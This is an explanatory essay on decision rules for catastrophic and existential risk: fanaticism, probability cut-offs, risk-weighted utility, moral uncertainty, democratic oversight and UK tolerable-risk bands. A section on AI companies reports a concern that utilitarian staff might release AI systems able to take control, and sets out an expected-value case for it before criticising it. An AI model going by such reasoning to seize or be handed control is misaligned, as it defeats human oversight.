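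Timidity has drawbacks even when success is unlikely from the start. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid official might think it at least as good as any project with a 9.9% chance of success, however many people the other project would save. Now suppose the first project is changed so that it saves 10,000 people when it succeeds, except that one success in a hundred saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the rare case, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves no one. If every change was an improvement, this final project is better than the original, so the official was wrong.

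Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas describe a gamble with a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a larger one, a 1/8 chance of a larger one still, and so on without end. If the prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic prefers the gamble to each of its possible results, and so would give up any winnings to play again. Fanatics also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every finite good. Even if our descendants were nearly sure that infinite value was impossible, fanatics among them would still devote almost all their resources to looking for it instead of building a utopia.

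### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

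Wilkinson also presents opponents of fanaticism with a dilemma. Suppose you think that no prize at odds of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Is there a prize at those odds that would be better than saving one person for certain?

- If there is, your ranking depends on scale. Multiply every number in that comparison by 1,000, and you switch to the sure option, although the odds and proportions are the same.
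- If no prize at those odds beats even the slightest certain benefit, your ranking must jump somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty. There will be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

People who think extra lives matter less once many have been saved will accept dependence on scale. Wilkinson replies that every further life adds the same amount of value. He also argues that opponents of fanaticism have to let their choices depend on remote events that nobody can change, so the best policy today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. He adds that these opponents often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

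A simpler argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from what is good for each person. Suppose a trillion people exist. A government can give ten more years of life to one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving all of them eleven more years. Everyone has the same chance of benefiting either way and would gain more from the gamble, so it looks better from each person's point of view, although it will almost certainly help nobody. An ex ante contractualist would have to choose it. The argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, because someone who cares about average welfare and thinks there is a limit to how good a life can be could also accept it. The encyclopedia also reports a result against fanaticism, which is that fanatics will sometimes give something up to avoid information and make series of choices that are certain to leave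 them worse off.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In everyday life, people ignore very small chances. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook who is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook may consider the effort, or whether the shops are open, but probably not the chance of killing someone on the way. As a formal rule, this means choosing a cut-off, dropping every outcome less probable than that, rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, then maximising expected value. With any cut-off above one in a trillion, the gamble on a quintillion lives is worth nothing.

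The rule also protects people from manipulation. Smith imagines a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if you refuse. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth and the war would kill several billion people, refusing causes several deaths in expectation. You would hand over the wallet if you maximised expected value, but with a cut-off you could ignore the threat and keep it.

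Nicholas J. J. Smith defends cut-offs by arguing that nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so a usable rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that people may ignore an outcome with no chance of happening, and he argues that a rule that tolerates error must also let them ignore one with almost no chance. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the cut-off itself. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. He adds that Nicholas Smith's preferred version sets the cut-off below the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

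A more practical difficulty is that whether a risk may be ignored depends on how officials group the outcomes, a problem Lazar also raised for fixed limits on breaching a constraint. In an example from Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, two commanders want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and risks below 0.3% may be ignored. If the first commander's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he must count the risk. The second commander's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. She faces two separate risks of 0.2%, so she may ignore both.

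The risky permit raises the same problem. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 50,000. The regulator has to count the catastrophe. But if the regulator lists extinction as a separate outcome, its chance is 1 in 5 million, which is below the cut-off, so the calculation leaves out all future generations.

A cut-off also ignores how bad the unlikely outcome would be. Barrington imagines a car with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if the car hits someone. If the chance of hitting someone is small enough to ignore, the rule treats driving this car as no worse than driving an ordinary one.

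Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small, fixed probability at each end, except to break ties. Regrouping outcomes then makes no difference, but the cut-off is still sharp. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The repair is also awkward for catastrophes, since the outcomes it ignores at the bad end are the unlikely catastrophes.

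Martin Smith suggests ignoring only abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A death on the way to the shops would need one, such as failed brakes, but a death in a lottery that kills whoever draws the marked ticket would not, so nobody could ignore the lottery's risk, however many tickets there were. This avoids most of the trouble with grouping, but ignored risks can still add up. Smith gives the example of a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any one fails. Each failure would be abnormal, so his rule might let residents ignore the danger. If each support had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse would be 18%. Smith leaves this version of the agglomeration problem open, and it also arises for ordinary cut-offs.

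### A ceiling on value

Fanaticism also fails if value has an upper limit. Suppose the first lives saved count in full, but each further life adds less, so that the total never exceeds the value of a trillion lives counted in full. The one-in-a-trillion gamble is then worth at most one life, and the government should save the 1,000. For example, if saving n lives is worth n/(1 + n/C), where C is the upper limit, the two options are about equal when C is 10^15.

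A ceiling on value needs no cut-off for small probabilities, and regrouping the outcomes doesn't affect it. The ceiling is a natural assumption about money, but for lives it faces the same objection as Lee-Stronach's bounded rule, that saving one person shouldn't matter less because others are saved too.

The ceiling can also favour bets on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians believe the past was also very good, but can't rule out an unlikely conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the historians are right, the world is already near the ceiling and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas helping even a few people adds much more if there was a conspiracy. The utopians might therefore choose a benefit that reaches only a few people, and only if there was a conspiracy, over one that reaches everyone alive if the historians are right.

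A matching floor on how bad things can get has worse results. Once an outcome is close to the floor, making it vastly worse hardly counts. An official in charge of preventing disasters might then prefer a risk of almost unlimited suffering to a slightly higher risk of much less suffering.

### How small are the probabilities in real policies?

These problems matter for policy only if real choices involve such tiny probabilities. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The prevention programme cuts the chance of extinction by the same amount, and the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and a $100 donation has a 1 in 1 trillion chance. With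 10^18 future lives at stake, the $100 donor faces the gamble on a quintillion lives, except that the alternative, giving the money to bednets, would save only a fortieth of a life on average.

A cut-off of one in a million would therefore defeat the case for the donation but not the case for the government programme. Greaves and MacAskill argue that small probabilities can reasonably guide action, noting that driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt.

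The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes two objections. First, wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, while the charge of fanaticism concerns large sacrifices. Second, the risk depends on the length of the journey. Someone who ignored any risk below one in a million could go without a seatbelt on 500 separate one-mile trips, yet would wear one on a single 500-mile trip. The post recommends judging the policy of wearing a seatbelt over a lifetime, in which the chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

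Judging actions together may also help justify the donor's $100, which is part of a much larger effort. A commenter on the post doubts this, because skipping the seatbelt today makes it easier for a driver to skip it next time, but one person's donation has little influence on what everyone else gives. This difficulty doesn't arise for a government that funds a whole programme.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off would give maxipok the stopping point it lacks. If there could be 10^24 future lives and bednets save a life for $4,000, expected value favours any $4,000 project that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10^24. Under the post's approach, funders would support the promising projects first, then return to bednets when the next project had only a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing extinction. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*,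 Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory changes the weight of every probability, not just the smallest. Her risk-weighted expected utility (REU) starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, from worst to best, then

REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

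where P₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least v₃, and so on. The function r expresses an attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a probability of 50% receives a weight of only 25%. A 50% chance of saving 100 people, and otherwise nobody, is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 lives instead of 50, and someone with this attitude would rather save 30 people for certain.

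REU does not rule out fanaticism. When r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of 1 in 10^24, so the gamble on a quintillion lives is worth a millionth of a life. But a prize of more than 10^27 lives would still make the gamble better than saving 1,000 lives. Beckstead and Thomas note that REU avoids fanaticism only if value has an upper limit or r gives some small probabilities no weight.

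Aversion to risk can strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Suppose survival has a fixed positive value V and extinction is worth nothing. With r(p) = p², a chance p of survival is worth p²V. Raising p from 98% to 99% then adds 0.0197V, nearly twice the 0.01V it would add under expected value. But if survival is less than 50% likely, a small increase in its chance adds less than it would under expected value.

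The same attitude makes regulators stricter. If American lives are valued at $7 million each, the chance of a global catastrophe at which the permit breaks even falls from 1 in 1,280 to about 1 in 2,560. This change is modest compared with the thousandfold disagreement among the experts.

### Pettigrew's argument about very bad futures

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that aversion to risk may count against preventing extinction, because survival could lead to a future worse than extinction. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), he accepts longtermists' consequentialism and their view of what is valuable, and questions only their use of expected value. The following invented numbers illustrate the argument, with extinction given a value of zero.

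| If humanity survives | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful long future | 10% | 1,000 |
| Ordinary future | 88% | 1 |
| Terrible long future | 2% | −1,000 |

The expected value of survival is about 81, so survival is much better than extinction. With r(p) = p², its value is

−1,000 + 0.98² × 1,001 + 0.1² × 999 ≈ −29

so extinction is better. The 10% chance of a wonderful future receives a weight of only 1%, while the 2% chance of a terrible one receives a weight of about 4%. The same weights count against even a small cut in the risk of extinction, such as from 1% to zero.

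Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this conclusion as a reason to reject the longtermist argument. A longtermist could reject the risk weighting instead. Wilkinson defends expected value for moral choices partly by arguing that many people make many separate decisions, so good and bad luck tend to average out. This argument is less convincing for extinction, since humanity has only one future.

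Another reply is that nearly all deontologists and contractualists forbid hastening extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. A government could still accept the weaker conclusion that it should not pay to make survival more likely for the sake of the far future. The prevention programme would still have its other justification, that it prevents an expected 5 million deaths among people alive now.

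The argument also depends on how likely the terrible future is. In the example, survival is better than extinction if the chance of a terrible future is below about 0.55%, and nobody has good evidence about whether it is. Governments could also try to reduce that chance. Halving it, and making an ordinary future more likely instead, would raise the risk-weighted value of survival by about 20, twice the gain in expected value. Someone who shares Pettigrew's worry therefore has a strong reason to work against permanent dictatorship and other lasting disasters.

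### Aversion to making no difference

These calculations apply risk aversion to how well the world goes. People can also be averse to the risk that their own efforts achieve nothing, which leads to very different choices. Suppose the prevention programme cuts the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75%. The table shows how many deaths prevented for certain would be worth as much as the programme, using r(p) = p² for both kinds of aversion.

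| Attitude | Equivalent number of deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| No aversion to risk | 5 million |
| Averse to risk in how the world turns out | 9.8 million |
| Averse to making no difference | 5,000 |

Someone averse to bad outcomes for the world values the programme as insurance. But there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the money will be wasted, so someone who wants to be sure of making a difference will prefer bednets by an even wider margin than before.

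Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2022) that this second attitude can conflict with wanting the world to go well. Suppose a country is certain to face one of two equally likely virus strains. It has a vaccine that would save 10 million people from strain A, and can exchange it for one that would save 11 million from strain B. The exchange is better, since the new vaccine has the same 50% chance of working and would save more people. But compared with keeping the first vaccine, exchanging it has a 50% chance of leading to 10 million more deaths and a 50% chance of preventing 11 million. Officials who are averse to risk in the difference they make will refuse the exchange.

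This attitude can also defeat its purpose when many people share it. Suppose each of 10,000 donors can either save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. With r(p) = p², each donor values the gamble at 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02 lives, so they all choose the sure option and save 10,000 people in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved between 14,000 and 26,000.

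## Deciding when people disagree about ethics

Two officials can agree on every probability and cost in the permit decision and still want opposite outcomes if one is a longtermist and the other counts only living citizens. Governments have to act before philosophers settle on a framework. An official could weigh each theory by how likely it is to be right, or the people affected could decide by a fair procedure, whatever theories they hold.

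Some philosophers think moral uncertainty should not change what anyone does. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what you ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on which ones you believe. Brian Weatherson defends it partly by arguing that a good person cares about other people, not about doing whatever turns out to be right. Many others find externalism implausible because people have only their uncertain beliefs about morality to go on.

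### Following the likeliest theory

Suppose a regulator has a credence (degree of belief) of 45% in cost-benefit analysis for Americans, 40% in a duty not to harm under which deaths the government causes count ten times, and 15% in longtermism with 10^14 future lives. The regulator accepts the most optimistic estimate of the permit's risk, 1 in a million, and values every life at $7 million. The table shows the net value of each option if citizens keep the money instead of spending it on saving lives abroad. The options include the limited licence, which keeps $900 billion of the benefit and a tenth of the risk.

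| Trillions of dollars | Credence | Full permit | Limited licence | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | 45% | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Duty not to harm | 40% | +0.65 | +0.87 | 0 |
| Longtermism | 15% | −6.0 | +0.20 | 0 |

The simplest rule, "My Favourite Theory", is to act on the theory you think is most likely to be true. Here that is cost-benefit analysis, so the regulator grants the full permit. The result depends on how people divide up the theories. If the regulator split cost-benefit analysis into three versions with different values of a statistical life, each with a credence of 15%, the duty not to harm would become the most likely theory and the regulator would choose the licence. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule, gave it up in 2022 after finding that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an alternative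 according to every theory the person thinks possible.

"My Favourite Option" means choosing the option most likely to be right. Under this rule, if the only options are the full permit and refusal, the regulator should grant the permit, because theories with a combined credence of 85% favour it. If the licence is also available, the regulator should choose that, because it is the most likely to be right, at 55%. The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. The encyclopedia points out that an act with a 51% chance of being slightly wrong is better than one with a 49% chance of being an atrocity, but My Favourite Option would recommend the second act.

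### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A third rule takes the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results and selects the option with the highest total. For the full permit, that gives

0.45 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.15 × (−6.0) ≈ −0.2

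or a loss of about $0.2 trillion. If refusal is the only alternative, the regulator should refuse, although 85% of their credence is in theories that favour the permit. The licence scores about +$0.8 trillion, so it is the best of the three.

If the future is larger, longtermism can determine the result with far less than 15% of the credence. The next table shows the minimum credence in longtermism that makes refusal better than the full permit, when the rest is split between the other two theories in the same proportions as before.

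| Future lives | Credence in longtermism needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | 12% |
| 10^18 | About 1 in 80,000 |
| 10^24 | About 1 in 80 billion |

With 10^18 future lives, a credence of 15% would block the licence too. This is another form of fanaticism, in which a small chance that a theory is true replaces a small chance of a huge prize. Theories other than longtermism can also dominate the decision. If breaching an absolute ban on risking innocent lives scored minus infinity, any credence in that ban would block the licence.

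At the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 1,000, all three theories favour refusing the full permit, so the regulator does not need to weigh them. A government should therefore check whether the theories disagree about a decision before trying to settle which is right.

### Is there a shared scale?

The calculation measured every theory in dollars, at $7 million per life. A regulator who compares theories this way has to know how the wrongness of causing a death under one theory compares with the loss of a future life under another. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, who could kill one person to save five. The best choice depends on whether four extra deaths matter more under utilitarianism than a killing matters under the ban. It is unclear what could make either answer correct, especially since at least one of the theories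 is false.

Some pairs of theories can be compared through a value they share. Suppose only welfare has value in one theory, while both welfare and beauty have value in another. It is natural to give a unit of welfare the same value in both, which sets a common scale. This method could work for cost-benefit analysis and longtermism, which might put the same value on an American life and differ only in whose lives count. It offers little help in comparing either with a Kantian theory. Other philosophers propose a universal scale for the judgements of all moral theories, but critics doubt that rival theories share one.

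Another approach gives every theory the same range by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. If the regulator can only grant or refuse the full permit, granting it then scores 0.85 and refusing it 0.15, so the regulator should grant it. On the dollar scale, they should refuse. The number of future lives no longer affects the result, which avoids domination. However, the method treats a choice that hardly matters on one theory as equally important to a choice on which, according to another, humanity's whole future depends.

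If there are 10^14 future lives, the limited licence ranks first on both scales. As with unknown probabilities, looking for another option may be easier than deciding which method is right.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom and Ord suggested a method that does not need a shared scale. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, here 45, 40 and 15 out of 100. The delegates bargain over many decisions and then vote. Longtermists have 15 seats however many future lives they expect. But they can concede on matters they care less about in return for support on extinction risk.

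A bare majority could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If only the full permit and refusal are on the agenda, the permit has an 85% chance. The cost-benefit delegates value this lottery at 0.85 × $1.00 trillion, or $0.85 trillion, less than the $0.90 trillion they would get for certain from the licence. The other delegates also prefer the licence to the lottery, so all the delegates can agree on the licence.

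But the outcome depends on the agenda. If the licence had been an option from the start, the cost-benefit delegates would have done better to hold out, because a 45% chance of the full permit and a 55% chance of the licence is worth about $0.95 trillion to them. They would still lose the final vote, by 55 to 45. Since the delegates don't exist, an official has to imagine their negotiations, and two officials may imagine different deals.

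### Opening risk research to democratic control

All of these methods start from someone's credences, and a government has no obvious way to choose whose. Cremer and Kemp (2024) add in *Democratising Risk* that methods for weighing theories tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other theories once the methods account for large future populations. They argue that research on existential risk is already biased towards total utilitarianism because its most influential work follows what they call the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that exploring forms of life beyond the human has value.

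Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men.

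They also worry about what governments might do in the name of survival. Bostrom has argued that extreme surveillance and policing may be necessary to stop individuals from using devastating technologies, but an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Leaders often use emergencies to gain lasting power. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity.

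Their proposals are to

- separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of what kind of society is best
- state moral and factual assumptions openly
- adopt methods from disaster research and climate science, which examine how societies' weaknesses turn hazards into disasters
- bring a wider range of people and approaches into the field
- let the public judge which risks are worth taking, through deliberation as well as surveys.

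They also want researchers to give more attention to moratoria and bans on dangerous technology.

One objection to Cremer and Kemp's argument is that researchers only give advice. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field seeks influence and has it, for example through a report by the United Nations Secretary-General and a think tank that advises the British government. Another objection is that an unpopular view may be correct, as opposition to slavery was when few people shared it. Cremer and Kemp agree that popularity does not show which theory is true, but they argue that relying on a single unusual theory is dangerous when nobody knows which theory is true.

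Ord proposes that when people disagree about values, humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether humanity's potential is safe until they have some idea of what that potential is. They accept that extinction is an easier case, since most people would agree to avoid it. Their criticism therefore applies to judgements about which kinds of society would count as existential catastrophes, but not to much of the work on pandemics and nuclear war.

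Democratic control would not always make policy safer. A majority of American voters might well approve the risky permit, because each would gain about $3,000 and most of the people at risk live abroad. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complains that longtermist accounts of AI avoid democratic questions, but raising those questions does not ensure a cautious policy.

### How the public weighs extinction

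The survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber described earlier shows how much the public's answer depends on what people are told. Without extra information, only about a fifth of participants thought that the step from 80% of people killed to extinction was worse than the step from peace to 80% killed. At least two-thirds of those who first read that survivors could have a utopian future thought so.

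The answers people gave without a briefing support Cremer and Kemp's claim that longtermist values are unusual, but a short text reversed the majority. A citizens' assembly on extinction could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on its briefing papers, so whoever wrote them would have a great deal of power. The utopia version also assumes a very good future, which is disputed. A fairer briefing would describe good, ordinary and terrible futures and how uncertain their chances are.

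People's views about adding happy lives to the world also vary with context, according to research by Caviola and colleagues that Cremer and Kemp cite. A government can't infer from any of this how much people would pay to reduce the risk of extinction, because someone may think extinction uniquely bad and still vote against a tax to make it slightly less likely.

### Would a cost-benefit policy be almost as safe?

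Shulman and Thornley think governments can avoid much of this dispute. They call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place. They expect this of any policy that treats the absence of later generations as a moral disaster far greater than any loss to people alive today. Under such a policy, a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restore civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts, and most citizens would stop supporting the policy.

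By contrast, funding every measure that passes a cost-benefit test would leave most people alive today better off. Shulman and Thornley add that it would reduce existential risk "by almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy. Longtermists should therefore campaign for the cost-benefit policy and try to persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges.

Whether the two policies would be almost equally effective depends on how quickly the returns on spending fall. Suppose each further $400 billion cuts the risk by half as much as the last. On the cautious figures, the first $400 billion cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $646 billion to Americans. The second would cut it by 0.05 points, worth only $323 billion, so the government should stop after the first. On Shulman and Thornley's more favourable figures, the first $400 billion cuts the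 risk by 0.5 points, and the next four instalments also pass the cost-benefit test. Now suppose each doubling of total spending cuts the risk by another 0.1 points. The cautious cost-benefit test would then justify spending $800 billion, while a longtermist government might continue to about $100 trillion, a third of ten years' national income.

| Returns on spending | Cut under cost-benefit policy | Cut under longtermist policy | Share achieved |
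|---|---|---|---|
| Each $400 billion achieves half as much, cautious figures | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 50% |
| Each $400 billion achieves half as much, favourable figures | 0.97 points | 1 point | 97% |
| Each doubling achieves the same, cautious figures | 0.2 points | 0.9 points | 22% |

The claim holds in the second case but not in the other two. It is still a conjecture because nobody has measured the returns. A weaker claim is easier to defend, because a longtermist policy does little good if voters soon repeal it. In the third case, a longtermist would still do better with the cost-benefit policy if the alternative had less than a 22% chance of lasting.

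The comparison is less favourable if the government also uses the cost-benefit test to issue permits. If it counts only American lives, at $7 million each, it would approve a technology worth $1 trillion that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe. Twenty such permits would add about one percentage point of risk, ten times what the prevention programme removes, and a longtermist government would refuse them all.

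### Utilitarian views at AI companies

A small group's moral views may also influence AI companies, which make many decisions without a public vote. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at these companies might gamble with human survival. Total utilitarians give equal weight to the well-being of every creature that can feel. If AI systems could feel, and could produce far more happiness than humans from the same resources, giving them nearly everything would maximize total well-being. Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such systems get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

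He accepts that perhaps none of the people he names want humanity to die out, but he worries that they might accept a risk of it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge permanently, utilitarian employees might see this as a disastrous loss of future happiness and release AI systems able to take control.

Suppose a civilisation of happy AI systems would be worth 1,000 times as much as one under permanent human control. Even with a 99% chance of losing everything, releasing the systems would then have 10 times the expected value of keeping control (0.01 × 1,000 = 10). But if human control were only temporary, a utilitarian should prefer to wait, because on Bostrom's figures, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

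The evidence that anyone would act this way is weak. Hendrycks cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, not survey results. Much of the rest concerns personal and professional ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but such ties do not show how anyone would act. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

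Defenders of utilitarianism can reply that it gives strong reasons to prevent an AI takeover, because a system with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's happiness, and AI systems might suffer or feel nothing. This answers the charge for systems whose goals nobody trusts, but it is less reassuring about someone who is confident that an AI system is conscious, happy and wise. Matthew Adelstein, one of the writers Hendrycks criticises, has argued for eventually giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly.

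Hendrycks suggests that the US government may eventually need to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies. He also recommends Eigenism, his own theory that people should care more about those to whom they are more closely connected. Adelstein had already criticized this theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, suggesting that it would make you matter 360 billion times more than a stranger abroad. Hendrycks's proposed replacement is therefore contestable too, though this does not answer his charge about utilitarians. Screening employees for their moral beliefs would also be hard to reconcile with freedom of thought. A rule that no individual or small group can release a powerful system would guard against the same danger without such screening.

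### Who speaks for people not yet born?

A vote among everyone alive would still exclude future generations. Giving them representatives does not avoid the dispute between theories, because someone has to decide how many votes the representatives get. The parliament would follow the wishes of the living if future people had no votes, but it would follow longtermist policy if each of 10^14 future people counted equally, because they would outvote the living by more than 12,000 to one. Contractualists and longtermists also disagree about whether the representatives should speak only for people who will exist anyway or also for those who will exist only if humanity survives.

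A narrower role is easier to justify. An official guardian could speak for people alive in 2200 on matters where their interests are fairly clear, such as not inheriting dangerous waste, a ruined climate or a permanent dictatorship. Nobody can ask those people what they want, so the guardian should not have the final say, but it could have the power to delay a decision and require the government to publish its reasons.

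Voters can legitimately decide to tax themselves $1,200 each for the prevention programme, and a later majority can cancel it. They have much weaker authority to approve the risky permit, since about 96% of the people it would endanger live abroad and have no vote. A vote also cannot settle whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. If the permit leads to extinction, no later electorate could correct the mistake, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority for irreversible risks.

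## Decision rules that governments and companies use

Safety inspectors, budget offices, courts and company boards make most decisions about whether to allow a dangerous technology. The rules they use often mix parts of several ethical frameworks.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

The most developed numerical rules come from industrial safety. In 1986, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE responded with a document on nuclear power, whose 1992 version divided risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended these bands to other industries in 2001. The consultancy Risktec lists the limits that hazardous industries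 around the world now generally use, expressed as a person's yearly chance of being killed.

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

According to Risktec, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the risk in the most dangerous jobs of the time, such as mining, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE did not derive the limit from a moral theory. Risktec considers it lenient for oil and gas plants, where typical risks are lower.

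*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, points out that a risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it is also "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. In court, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires the employer to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. In evidence to the Sizewell inquiry, HSE suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for workers, and between two and ten times for the public, depending on how high the risk was.

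Suppose a chemical store has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill all 50 people living next to it. Each resident's risk falls in the middle band. A containment wall costing £1 million would remove the danger for 30 years. It would save an expected 50 × 30/20,000 = 0.075 lives, worth £150,000 at £2 million per life, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the operator must spend up to ten times the benefit, the limit is £1.5 million and the operator has to build the wall. If the factor is two, the limit is £300,000 and the operator doesn't have to build it.

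The British system combines elements of several frameworks. The upper limits protect each person separately, like a risk threshold in deontology, while the ALARP test is a cost-benefit analysis weighted towards safety. The rule for the lowest band is close to ignoring small probabilities, although employers must still take precautions that are cheap enough. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* says the bands apply even to risks nobody can quantify, and counts society's sense of fairness as a reason to control a risk.

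Regulators can use ALARP to decide when precautions are needed, how to compare them and when to stop adding more. It helps them judge whether an activity should be safer, but not whether its benefits justify doing it at all.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk don't reflect how many people could die in a single accident, so regulators also use frequency-number (F-N) curves, which set the maximum permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this limit to other death tolls by making the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, which gives 0.01/N a year. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites used 0.001/N², which is much stricter for large accidents.

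| Deaths, at least | British figure, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 25 billion trillion |

Nuclear regulators set separate targets. For accidents at a British nuclear site that kill 100 or more people, including later deaths from cancer, the basic limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the goal is 1 in 10 million. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. That comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

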